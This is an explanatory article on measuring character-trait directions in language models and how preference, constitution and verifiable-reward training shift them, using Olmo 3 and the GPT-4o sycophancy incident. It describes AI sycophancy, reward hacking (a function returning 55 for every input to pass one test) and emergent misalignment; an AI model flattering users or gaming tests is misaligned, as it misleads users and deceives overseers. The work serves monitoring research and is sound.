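# How preference, constitution and verifiable-reward training shape character-trait directions in language models

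## What are trait directions, and which kinds of training are being compared?

A large language model produces text through many steps of computation on long lists of numbers called activations. Some character traits correspond to a particular direction in those numbers. For example, the activations lie further along the direction for flattery when the model flatters than when it does not. Such a direction is a trait direction, which many papers call a persona vector. Anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can measure trait directions before, during and after training to study how training affects the model's character without relying on its answers alone.

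Flattery is the trait that has caused the most public trouble. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

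The checks before launch had missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. In an early assessment afterwards, OpenAI said it believed that several changes made at once, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened the main signal that was keeping sycophancy down. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it because the weights of GPT-4o are not public.

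Researchers can use models with open weights to study whether someone could have seen the change inside the model before it reached users, and which part of the training produced it.

### Directions in the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, about thirty in a small model. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and those of earlier tokens, and adds it to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

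The idea that a direction among such vectors can represent a concept is older than chatbots. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert traces it to Word2vec, an early method for giving each word a vector, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so that difference represents the concept. A trait direction is the same kind of difference in the residual stream. It is the average activation over responses that show a trait minus the average over responses that do not.

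The projection of a model's activation onto a trait direction measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, the flattery direction were (0.6, 0.8), and the model's activation at some point were (5, 10). The projection would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If the same prompt gave 14 after an update, the model would have moved towards flattery on this measure. A separate test would be needed to show whether it also flattered more.

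### From raw text to a chat model

Developers train chat models in stages. Olmo 3, an open model family, is a useful example because its makers published the data and saved copies of the model (checkpoints) from each stage. The report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a long first phase that produces a base model, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, the model is trained on enormous quantities of text and scored by the probability it gave to the token that came next, so no one has to judge its output. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions.

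Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same scoring rule but changes the training text to prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to give high probability to each token of those answers. What counts as good depends on who or what wrote or selected the answers, which is now often another model. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million examples at this stage, some from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

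Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one chosen and the other rejected. Either people or a model can make that choice. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 260,000 pairs. In roughly half of them, the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, was automatically chosen over the answer from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the large model writes better. In most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models.

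The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The data are prompts without example responses, about 105,000 of them for Olmo 3. The model writes its own responses and a program checks them. Lambert gives two examples in *Lecture 5*. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the model earns a reward of 1 when the answer extracted from its response is 77. If the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the model earns a reward of 1 when the code passes tests, such as returning 55 for n = 10.

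Comparing checkpoints from every training stage can show where a behaviour came in, as it has for one kind of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models they studied answer correctly, then had a simulated user object to the answer in 11 ways. Olmo 3 dropped its correct answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after preference training, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR.

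The effect of preference training on sycophancy depends on the preference data. When Blank and colleagues trained on the Qwen pairs alone, the sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as the better ones, it fell to 0.6%. Qwen3-32B is itself 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B on this test, and the model trained on their answers acquired this difference. In Tülu 3, an earlier open model whose preference data came from a judge choosing among many models' answers, sycophancy went down slightly at the same stage. The result is uncomfortable because the Olmo 3 preference data contain no overt example of a model caving in to a user, so a person reading the pairs would have found nothing to object to.

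### One objective, several rewards

Preference training and RLVR look like different activities, but a single formula covers both:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the model in training and r(x, y) the reward for that response. The reference model π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model from before the stage began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. It is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over responses that π generates. Training therefore favors high reward but penalizes movement away from π_ref, with β setting the strength of the penalty.

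If training has raised the probability of a flattering answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, each time the model gives that answer it adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the average. With β at 0.1, the penalty then subtracts 0.23 from the reward, so a small gain in reward will not offset a large change in behaviour. The penalty exists because rewards are imperfect, and a model trained without it may end up producing strange text that scores well.

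The kinds of training differ in the reward, r. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main subject of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), r is a learned preference score. Developers collect people's comparisons of answers and fit a second network, the reward model, so that the probability of preferring the first answer to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. A one-point lead means that people would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. If those people like answers that agree with them, the score will rise with agreement.

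Constitution-based training uses written principles to judge answers. Anthropic introduced the approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI, and Lambert's *Lecture 7* describes its two parts. First, the model criticises and revises its own answers using principles such as "Is the answer truthful?", and the revised answers become fine-tuning data. Then a model receives a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. These choices replace human comparisons. A constitution in this sense is used during training, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec states how the finished model should behave.

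In RLVR, r is the result of a check, commonly 0 or 1, rather than a learned judge's score. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team chose RLVR because every prompt in the model's reinforcement-learning data could be checked unambiguously by a program, so training didn't need a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the signal.

Real training runs mix these sources, and Lambert warns that the clean distinction is mostly a teaching device. Rubrics, for instance, lie between a constitution and a check. Lambert reproduces one for a task in which a model suggests five artifacts for a museum exhibit. A program could nearly verify the hard rule "exactly five distinct artifacts", but "engaging language" is left to a judge's taste. GPT-4o's training also mixed sources. OpenAI says its reward signals are meant to capture, among other things, correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement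 with the Model Spec and whether users like the responses, which partly explains why the company had trouble saying what had gone wrong.

### The reward is one thing and the algorithm another

DPO and RLVR describe different aspects of training, though papers often contrast them as if they were two options of the same kind. DPO (direct preference optimization) is a procedure for updating the model, while RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) refers to the source of the reward.

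The procedure rests on a piece of algebra. The objective above has a known best solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. So there is no need to train a reward model at all. One can put the log-ratio straight into the preference formula and minimise

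$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

over pairs of a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. The loss depends only on the contrast between the two, which fits the finding of Blank and colleagues that plain fine-tuning on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy.

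Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm most closely tied to RLVR. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, each response gets a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model trained on, used groups of eight to train Olmo 3 this way. If two of the eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. In the original form of GRPO, each correct response gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

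GRPO doesn't require a 0/1 check and works just as well with scores from a reward model or from a judge that applies a constitution. A constitution can also be used without reinforcement learning. Open Character Training, a public recipe by Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and Hubinger, uses written descriptions of a character to generate preference pairs, then trains the model on them with DPO (Lambert, *Lecture 13*).

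In Olmo 3, the DPO stage trains the model on answers that other models wrote beforehand, whereas the GRPO stage trains it on answers it has just written itself. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the GRPO stage also has no divergence penalty. Lambert reports that RLVR on mathematics usually sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero, although developers have begun to bring the penalty back for long tasks with tools. If a trait direction moves during DPO but not during RLVR, the cause might be the reward, the origin of the answers or the missing penalty.

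### The traits, and what there is to find out

Most of the research concerns three traits. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. It includes flattery and giving way on facts, though Blank and colleagues measured only the latter. Proneness to hallucination is the tendency to present invented facts as if they were known. Malice, which most papers call "evil", is the disposition to harm or manipulate people.

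*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides "evil" into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks out of wounded pride when challenged, harm in the name of a moral ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare in the "evil" text that the paper's models produced, so a direction extracted from such text is probably of little use for studying a model that does harm out of conviction.

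Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow task. For example, a model fine-tuned on computer code with security holes can start to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes trait directions as the explanation, hypothesising that a single direction can elicit a wide range of behaviour already present in the weights. Reward hacking is another training failure, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. For example, a Fibonacci function that returns 55 for every input will pass a test that tries only n = 10.

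Reward hacking is also why we can't assume that checkable rewards leave a model's character unchanged. Checking a sum does not reward or penalize flattery, but a model that learns to cheat on its tests may be learning something more general. Researchers therefore need to measure whether training on preferences or on a written constitution changes trait directions differently from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A second, practical question is whether developers can track these directions during training and detect a change like the one in GPT-4o before users do.

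## How is a trait direction extracted, and what can be measured with it?

A trait direction is the difference between two averages. Researchers differ in how they obtain the responses used to compute those averages and in how they use the direction, and some of these choices change the result even when the model stays the same.

### From a description to a vector

The procedure starts with a description of the trait in ordinary words, such as a preference for jokes, wordplay and a playful tone for humour. A language model can then write the rest: opposed instructions, questions and a scoring rubric. *PERSONA* (2026), a paper on controlling a model's personality by adding and subtracting trait directions, describes such a pipeline. Its main experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the instructions, but instructions from small open models also gave strong results, so which model writes them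 seems to matter little, at least for steering.

In each pair of instructions, one tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it to show the opposite. In a chat model, they go in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation. The model answers every question under both instructions. A good question lets the model show the trait but doesn't mention it. For malice, a useful question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, because a malicious model and a kind one would answer it differently.

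*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* uses descriptions of a man called Alex instead of system prompts, which base models do not reliably follow. In one pair of descriptions, Alex either drops his opinions as soon as he senses disagreement or prides himself on intellectual honesty. The model then continues a sentence that begins with someone asking Alex whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 such openings give 100 combinations for each trait.

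A model doesn't always follow the instruction, so a second model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. In this study the judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and a response had to score above 50 on both to be kept. Filtering can leave no usable responses. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that this happened when OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write malicious responses. If training makes a model refuse more often but not every time, the responses that still pass may be milder or stranger than before, and the direction could change because the examples changed.

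For each response that passes, researchers record the residual stream at a chosen layer ℓ and average it over the tokens of the response. This gives one vector per response, $h_\ell(x)$. With $D^+$ for the responses that show the trait and $D^-$ for those that do not, the trait direction is

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h_\ell(x)$$

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the two averages were (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 0). The direction would be their difference, (2, 0, 2). Its second number is zero because the two averages have the same second number, and the topics of the questions should largely cancel out for the same reason. Any other difference between the groups remains. If flattering answers also tend to be longer and have more exclamation marks, the flattery direction will partly reflect those differences too.

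Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used much the same method on a larger scale in *The Assistant Axis*, first for 275 roles, such as editor and jester, and then for 240 traits. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 responses. A judge sorted these into full, partial and no role-play, and the researchers kept the full and partial groups separate. A role such as "robot" could therefore have two directions, one for when the model fully becomes the robot and one for when it acts a little robotic but still calls itself an AI.

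### Checking the direction by steering

Any two piles of responses have a difference of means, so researchers need to check that the one they have found does something. They add the direction to the residual stream while the model writes, which is called steering, and see whether the trait scores go up. The version in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* is

$$h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

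where $\lVert v_\ell\rVert$ is the length of the direction, $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. In the toy example, take an activation of (1, 4, 1), whose length is 4.24, and suppose that this is also the average length. With c at 0.5, steering adds (1.5, 0, 1.5) and the activation becomes (2.5, 4, 2.5).

The study used c = 0.5 for most traits in the Olmo 3 base model, which is a large push, half as long as a typical activation. A push that large might change the scores whatever its direction, so the researchers also tested two kinds of control at the same size: random directions, and directions built from the same responses with shuffled labels. The real directions moved the trait scores three to ten times as far as the controls did. For sycophancy, the real direction raised the score by as much as 42.5 points, while the controls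 lowered it in eight of ten cases. This is good evidence that the directions are specific to their traits. Zeng and colleagues steered far more traits (53) but acknowledge that they ran no such controls.

Steering also helps researchers choose the layer. Zeng and colleagues tried several layers and strengths for each trait and found that layer 20 was most often best in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the search took 9.6 hours per trait on a single H100 GPU, which is too slow to repeat at every checkpoint of a training run. The Olmo 3 researchers chose one layer for each trait and kept it for all base-model checkpoints. Using the same layer also avoids mistaking a difference between layers for a difference between checkpoints.

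Researchers also have to choose the steering strength carefully. Lambert reports that for nine of the ten directions in *PERSONA*, measured personality scores rose almost linearly with steering strength. Beyond some point, though, the text becomes incoherent. Early checkpoints of Apertus, a second open model in the pretraining study, lost coherence when steered towards malice at c = 0.5, so the researchers had to reduce c to 0.2.

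### Four things to measure

The claim that training "strengthened" or "changed" a trait direction is ambiguous, because it could refer to at least four different quantities.

The first is position, which is how far along the direction the model's activations lie when nobody has asked it to show the trait. It is the projection

$$p=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where h is the average activation over ordinary responses. If this default activation is (1, 4, 1), then p = 4/2.83 = 1.41. If training moves it to (2, 4, 1), position rises to 2.12. Lu and colleagues used projection in this way to find where a chat model's default character sits among their roles. On the main axis of difference between roles it lay close to one end, near evaluators and consultants and far from bards and ghosts.

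Rotation is a change in the direction itself. Researchers extract the direction again after training and compute the cosine similarity of the old and new versions:

$$\cos(v,v')=\frac{v\cdot v'}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert v'\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the toy direction is (2, 1, 2) the second time, the cosine is 8/(2.83 × 3) = 0.94, an angle of about 19 degrees. Real directions have several thousand numbers instead of three, and two random directions of that length almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 is a clear resemblance.

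Steering gain is the average trait score with steering minus the average without it. A model whose sycophancy score goes from 10 to 55 has a gain of 45.

Readability is how well a linear classifier can use activations alone to distinguish responses that show the trait from those that do not. The simplest classifier projects each response's activations onto a direction and compares the resulting values. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random response with the trait gets a higher value than a random response without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

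### Why the measurements can disagree

Position describes the model's ordinary answers, while the trait direction comes from answers the model wrote under opposed instructions. Position can therefore rise without the direction rotating. This happens if the model becomes more flattering by default but its answers under instructions to flatter or to be frank don't change.

Steering gain, the amount that steering raises a model's trait score, can fall after training because the model already shows the trait without steering or because steering has become less effective. Suppose steering raises a model's score from 20 to 80 before training and from 75 to 85 afterward. The gain drops from 60 to 10 because the trained model shows the trait most of the time without steering. But a model whose score rises only from 5 to 15 also has a gain of 10. Zeng and colleagues distinguish these cases by reporting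 the unsteered score beside the gain. All nine traits they considered useful in an agent, such as resourcefulness, had high unsteered scores and little gain in both of their models. The low gains alone would have made these traits look difficult to produce by steering.

Readability depends on how much responses vary within each group as well as on the distance between the group averages. Suppose that in the toy example, the first number has a variance of 4 within each group and the third has a variance of 1, and that the two are uncorrelated and normally distributed. Projecting onto (2, 0, 2) gives an AUROC of about 0.90. If training raises the first variance to 16 without changing the averages, the direction stays the same but its AUROC falls to about 0.75.

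The best direction for detecting a trait may not be the best for steering, as the same toy numbers show. A detector should rely less on the first number, which is noisy, and more on the third. The Fisher discriminant does this by dividing each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 0, 2) and raises AUROC from 0.90 to 0.94. But there is no reason to think that pushing an activation along (0.5, 0, 2) would make a model flatter more, because the groups still differ along (2, 0, 2).

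Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three open models from different families. They used a formula with an adjustable setting λ,

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within each group and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that takes full account of the variation, and a very large one gives back the plain difference of means. They then tried every direction along this range for detecting and for steering. To keep the steering comparison fair, they adjusted the strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

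In all three models, the best direction for steering truthfulness or sentiment was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detecting it. Repeating the test at ten layers gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases. Truthfulness and sentiment aren't quite character traits, but their directions are computed in the same way. If a trait becomes harder to detect after training, that is therefore weak evidence that it has become harder to steer. Someone who trains a classifier and steers with its direction will probably underestimate the steering gain.

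A direction can also rotate a long way and still steer a model toward the trait. The Olmo 3 researchers extracted malice directions from the same finished base model in three ways: from the descriptions of Alex, from dialogues in which he speaks, and from short stories. The cosines between the three directions were all below 0.5, so the angles exceeded 60 degrees. All three still raised malice scores, on average by about 10 to 13 points. In dialogues, the direction from stories raised them more than the direction from dialogues did. The kind of malice differed somewhat, though, with the direction from descriptions bringing out more wounded pride and the direction from dialogues bringing out more harm in the name of an ideal. A large rotation might therefore mean that the nature of the trait has changed even when its overall score has not.

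### Choices that change the result

Researchers can measure the projection onto a trait direction at the last token of the prompt or average it over the response tokens. Lambert reports that the projection at the last prompt token predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the response, which makes it useful for warning of the trait before the model has written anything. It is also better for comparing two models, because both have processed the same text. Two models usually write different responses, so a difference in their response averages mixes what they wrote with how they process it.

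Running the same responses through both models removes the difference in text. Lu and colleagues ran responses from the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 27B through the base version and found that the main axes of difference between roles were nearly identical in the two versions. This is good evidence that the base model represents those differences when it processes such text, but it doesn't show how often the base model would generate such text itself.

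Researchers can keep one direction throughout training or extract a new one at each checkpoint. In the toy example, the default activation moved from (1, 4, 1) to (2, 4, 1), and its position on the original direction rose by 0.71. On the new direction, (2, 1, 2), the second activation has a position of 3.33. Using each checkpoint's own direction would therefore give a rise of 1.92, from 1.41 to 3.33. Most of that rise comes from the activation's second number, which was 4 both before and after training. A fixed direction avoids this error, as long as it still represents the trait in the later model.

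Position also depends on the size of the activation. If training doubled every number in the default activation, position would double from 1.41 to 2.83, although the balance between the trait and everything else had not changed. Dividing position by the length of the activation corrects for this, and turns the toy readings of 1.41 and 2.12 into 0.33 and 0.46. The problem is especially large between model families. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average within-group variance per number was about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model, so a shift of one unit would be very large in the Llama model and negligible in the Gemma model.

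Changing the judge has only a small effect on the direction. In the Olmo 3 study, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced directions that had cosines of at least 0.93 with the old ones for all four traits. A new judge can therefore rotate the direction on an unchanged model at least as much as the toy example's two checkpoints differ, with their cosine of 0.94. A study that reports rotation should first extract the direction twice from the same checkpoint.

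Steering gain depends more on the judge, since the judge's scores are the measurement. On average, the malice direction from dialogues was the weakest of the three when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and the strongest when DeepSeek was. Two human raters each agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91% of the pairs they saw, but the researchers had chosen pairs in which one response scored below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such easy cases is weak evidence of how reliable the scores are in the middle of the scale, where the cut-off of 50 lies.

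### The same trait in a different persona

Almost all of these directions come from a model in its default character, with only the trait instruction added. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) tests whether the directions change when models are prompted to adopt various personas, extracting them again in each one. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona, and the differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas. Where the directions differed, steering produced different behaviour and classifiers differed in how well they worked.

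Training may change a model's default persona, which makes it hard to compare training methods using a direction extracted from the original model. For example, one copy of a model might be trained on a constitution that describes a warm and principled character, and another on mathematics with checkable answers. The original model's sycophancy direction may fit the mathematics-trained copy well and the constitution-trained copy badly. If the constitution-trained copy then moves less along this direction, the constitution could have kept sycophancy down, or the direction could just no longer measure it properly. Distinguishing these explanations would require labelled sycophantic and frank responses from each copy, and a check that the original direction still separates them.

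Other directions may be less fragile. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, also from ICML 2026, describes a direction in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. It kept tracking the models' preferences as those preferences shifted across a range of prompts and situations. The two results can both be right, because a preference between tasks is not a trait, and this direction came from training a classifier on choices instead of subtracting means. Together, they suggest testing each direction to see whether it can still be read under a new persona.

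### Many vectors with the same effect

Suppose the later layers of the toy model ignored the second number. Steering with (2, 0, 2), (2, 1, 2) or (2, 5, 2) would then have exactly the same effect on the output, although the first and last have a cosine of only 0.49, so no steering experiment could show which was the "real" direction. An activation's position would still depend on which direction was used. For example, the activation (1, 4, 1) has a position of 1.41 on the first and 4.18 on the last.

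Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a steering vector v cannot be identified from a real model's behaviour, because infinitely many other vectors steer the model identically. For small pushes, steering with v changes the output by approximately αJv, where α is the steering strength and J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, any multiple of v₀ can be added to v without changing the output.

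The algebra is sound, but its practical importance depends on how many such vectors a real model has, and the evidence for that is weaker than the paper suggests. Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted directions for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and added random vectors at right angles to them. Trait scores changed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and an effect below 0.2 is conventionally considered negligible. But the random vectors had length 1, so if a trait vector was much longer, adding one would hardly have changed its direction.

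Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested random vectors as long as the trait direction, measuring how far they moved the model's raw scores for the next token. Adding a random vector moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as the trait direction did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama, so the later layers clearly respond to random vectors too. They stress that replacing the trait direction with a random vector moved the scores further than adding one did. This is unsurprising, because replacing a vector with another of equal length at right angles to it moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the new vector. From geometry alone, we would expect adding to have about 0.71 times the effect of replacing, and the five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

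Their other experiment compares the difference of means with a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet texts steered with each direction got similar trait scores. Because the experiment compares the steered texts only with each other, the scores could be similar because both directions had little effect.

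Successful steering shows that a direction has an effect, but not that it is the only direction that does or the one the model normally uses. The argument still supports this limited conclusion, as do the three malice directions from Olmo 3. The extraction recipe gives a single direction for a given model and set of responses, but showing that this direction represents the trait requires more evidence than steering.

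A low cosine between the sycophancy directions of two differently trained models is therefore not enough to show that sycophancy works differently in them. The directions may differ mostly in components that have little effect on what the models write. A better test is to steer each model with the other's direction. If both directions work equally well in both models, the difference between them probably has little effect on how sycophantic the models are, although it could still affect the kind of sycophancy.

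Directions from different model families can't be compared directly by cosine, because the models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions and their coordinates have no shared meaning. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's on neutral text. Classifiers transferred through this map kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. Such a map also adds errors, which could easily be larger than the effect of a training method. The safest comparison therefore starts both kinds of training from the same checkpoint, so that the residual stream's coordinates begin with the same meaning and the original direction can serve as a shared reference.

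## Does post-training create trait directions, and which stage changes them most?

Post-training could create a chat model's sycophancy direction, or pretraining could create it and post-training could change only how the model uses it. Steering helps distinguish these possibilities. If a direction taken from the base model also makes the chat model more sycophantic, post-training did not have to create it.

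*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports this test for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. It extracts directions for malice, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in pretraining, and again after SFT, DPO and RLVR. All the checkpoints come from the same model's training, so any difference between two of them is due to either the training in between or the measurement.

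### Directions appear early in pretraining

After 4.2 billion tokens, the model could not write coherently enough for the extraction recipe to work. After 8.4 billion, it could write coherently about a malicious Alex, but the text itself wasn't malicious. After 12.6 billion, the recipe worked for malice, sycophancy and impoliteness, and steering that checkpoint with its own directions raised the three scores by 9.7, 12.1 and 16.9 points. Pretraining took about 6 trillion tokens, so these directions had formed within the first 0.22% of it. They could have formed earlier, since the recipe can't find a direction until the model can write text that shows the trait.

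The early model was still crude after 21 billion tokens. In one example, the researchers gave it an opening about how Alex would deal with business competitors. Without steering, the model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the malice direction added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. The judge gave the steered text 89.5 out of 100 for malice but only 61.6 for coherence.

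The recipe produced a humour direction later, at 21 billion tokens, and at the end of pretraining, steering with it still raised scores by only 5.3 points. The researchers suggest that malice is simple and common online, while jokes take more skill with language. That may be right, but they also steered humour with a weaker push, 0.3 of the typical activation length instead of 0.5, which alone would reduce the gain.

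The directions rotated by roughly 73 degrees after they first appeared, with a cosine of about 0.3 between the earliest and final versions. The rotation was gradual, and fastest near the start. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar directions throughout, which wouldn't happen if most of the difference were noise. Some of it could still be noise, because early checkpoints tended to produce fewer usable responses and an average over few responses is less reliable.

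The model's malicious text also featured cruelty for pleasure more often, and its sycophantic text less often avoided responding directly to someone's problematic view. On a two-dimensional map of all the directions, the malice and impoliteness directions moved in parallel, while the sycophancy direction stayed close to where it began.

### Do base-model directions still work in the chat model?

The researchers next added the base-model directions to the finished chat model. Directions from the end of pretraining raised its malice score by 11.3 points, its impoliteness by 9.6, its sycophancy by 7.1 and its humour by 1.2. All four increases were statistically significant. So post-training did not have to create directions from scratch for at least the first three traits.

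The study also makes the stronger claim that directions from the very beginning of pretraining remain effective in the finished model, but its results support this well only for sycophancy. The earliest sycophancy direction raised the finished model's score by 4.7 points, about two-thirds of the increase from the final base direction. The earliest malice direction raised malice by 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which is too small to matter in practice. The increase was still statistically significant, probably because an unsteered chat model scores almost zero on malice every time, so even a tiny rise is detectable. For impoliteness, no direction from the first 1.25 trillion tokens had a significant effect, and the first that did came from about halfway through pretraining.

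If steering worked linearly and only the final base direction mattered, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to it would have about 30% of its effect, or 3.4 points for malice and 2.1 for sycophancy. The measured effect was well below this estimate for malice and above it for sycophancy, which fits with the sycophancy direction having moved least on the map.

The finished model's own directions also work better than those from the base model. At the same layer and strength, its own sycophancy direction raised the score by 20.1 points, compared with 7.1 for the final base direction. For malice, the increases were 19.4 and 11.3 points. The study's summary that post-training "only tunes its volume" therefore seems too strong, because if only the strength had changed, the base direction would work just as well. The gap may instead come from prompt format, since the researchers prompted the chat models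 in a different format from the base model, and a change of format alone can rotate a direction a long way. The study gives no cosines between base and post-trained directions, so how far SFT, DPO and RLVR each rotated them is unknown.

### Which stage has the largest effect?

The table shows the study's steering gains for the final base model and the three post-trained versions. For each trait, the upper row uses a direction extracted from the model being steered, and the lower row uses the direction from the final base model.

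| Trait | Source of direction | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | Steered model | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| | Final base model | as above | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophancy | Steered model | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| | Final base model | as above | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impoliteness | Steered model | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| | Final base model | as above | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
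| Humour | Steered model | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| | Final base model | as above | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* concludes that post-training suppresses these traits mainly during DPO and that RLVR reduces them only marginally further. The evidence for malice is strong, because all 15 malice directions, taken from different points in pretraining, had a smaller effect after DPO than after SFT. Their average gain fell from 11.6 points after SFT to 4.1 after DPO and 3.4 after RLVR. All 15 impoliteness directions also weakened at DPO.

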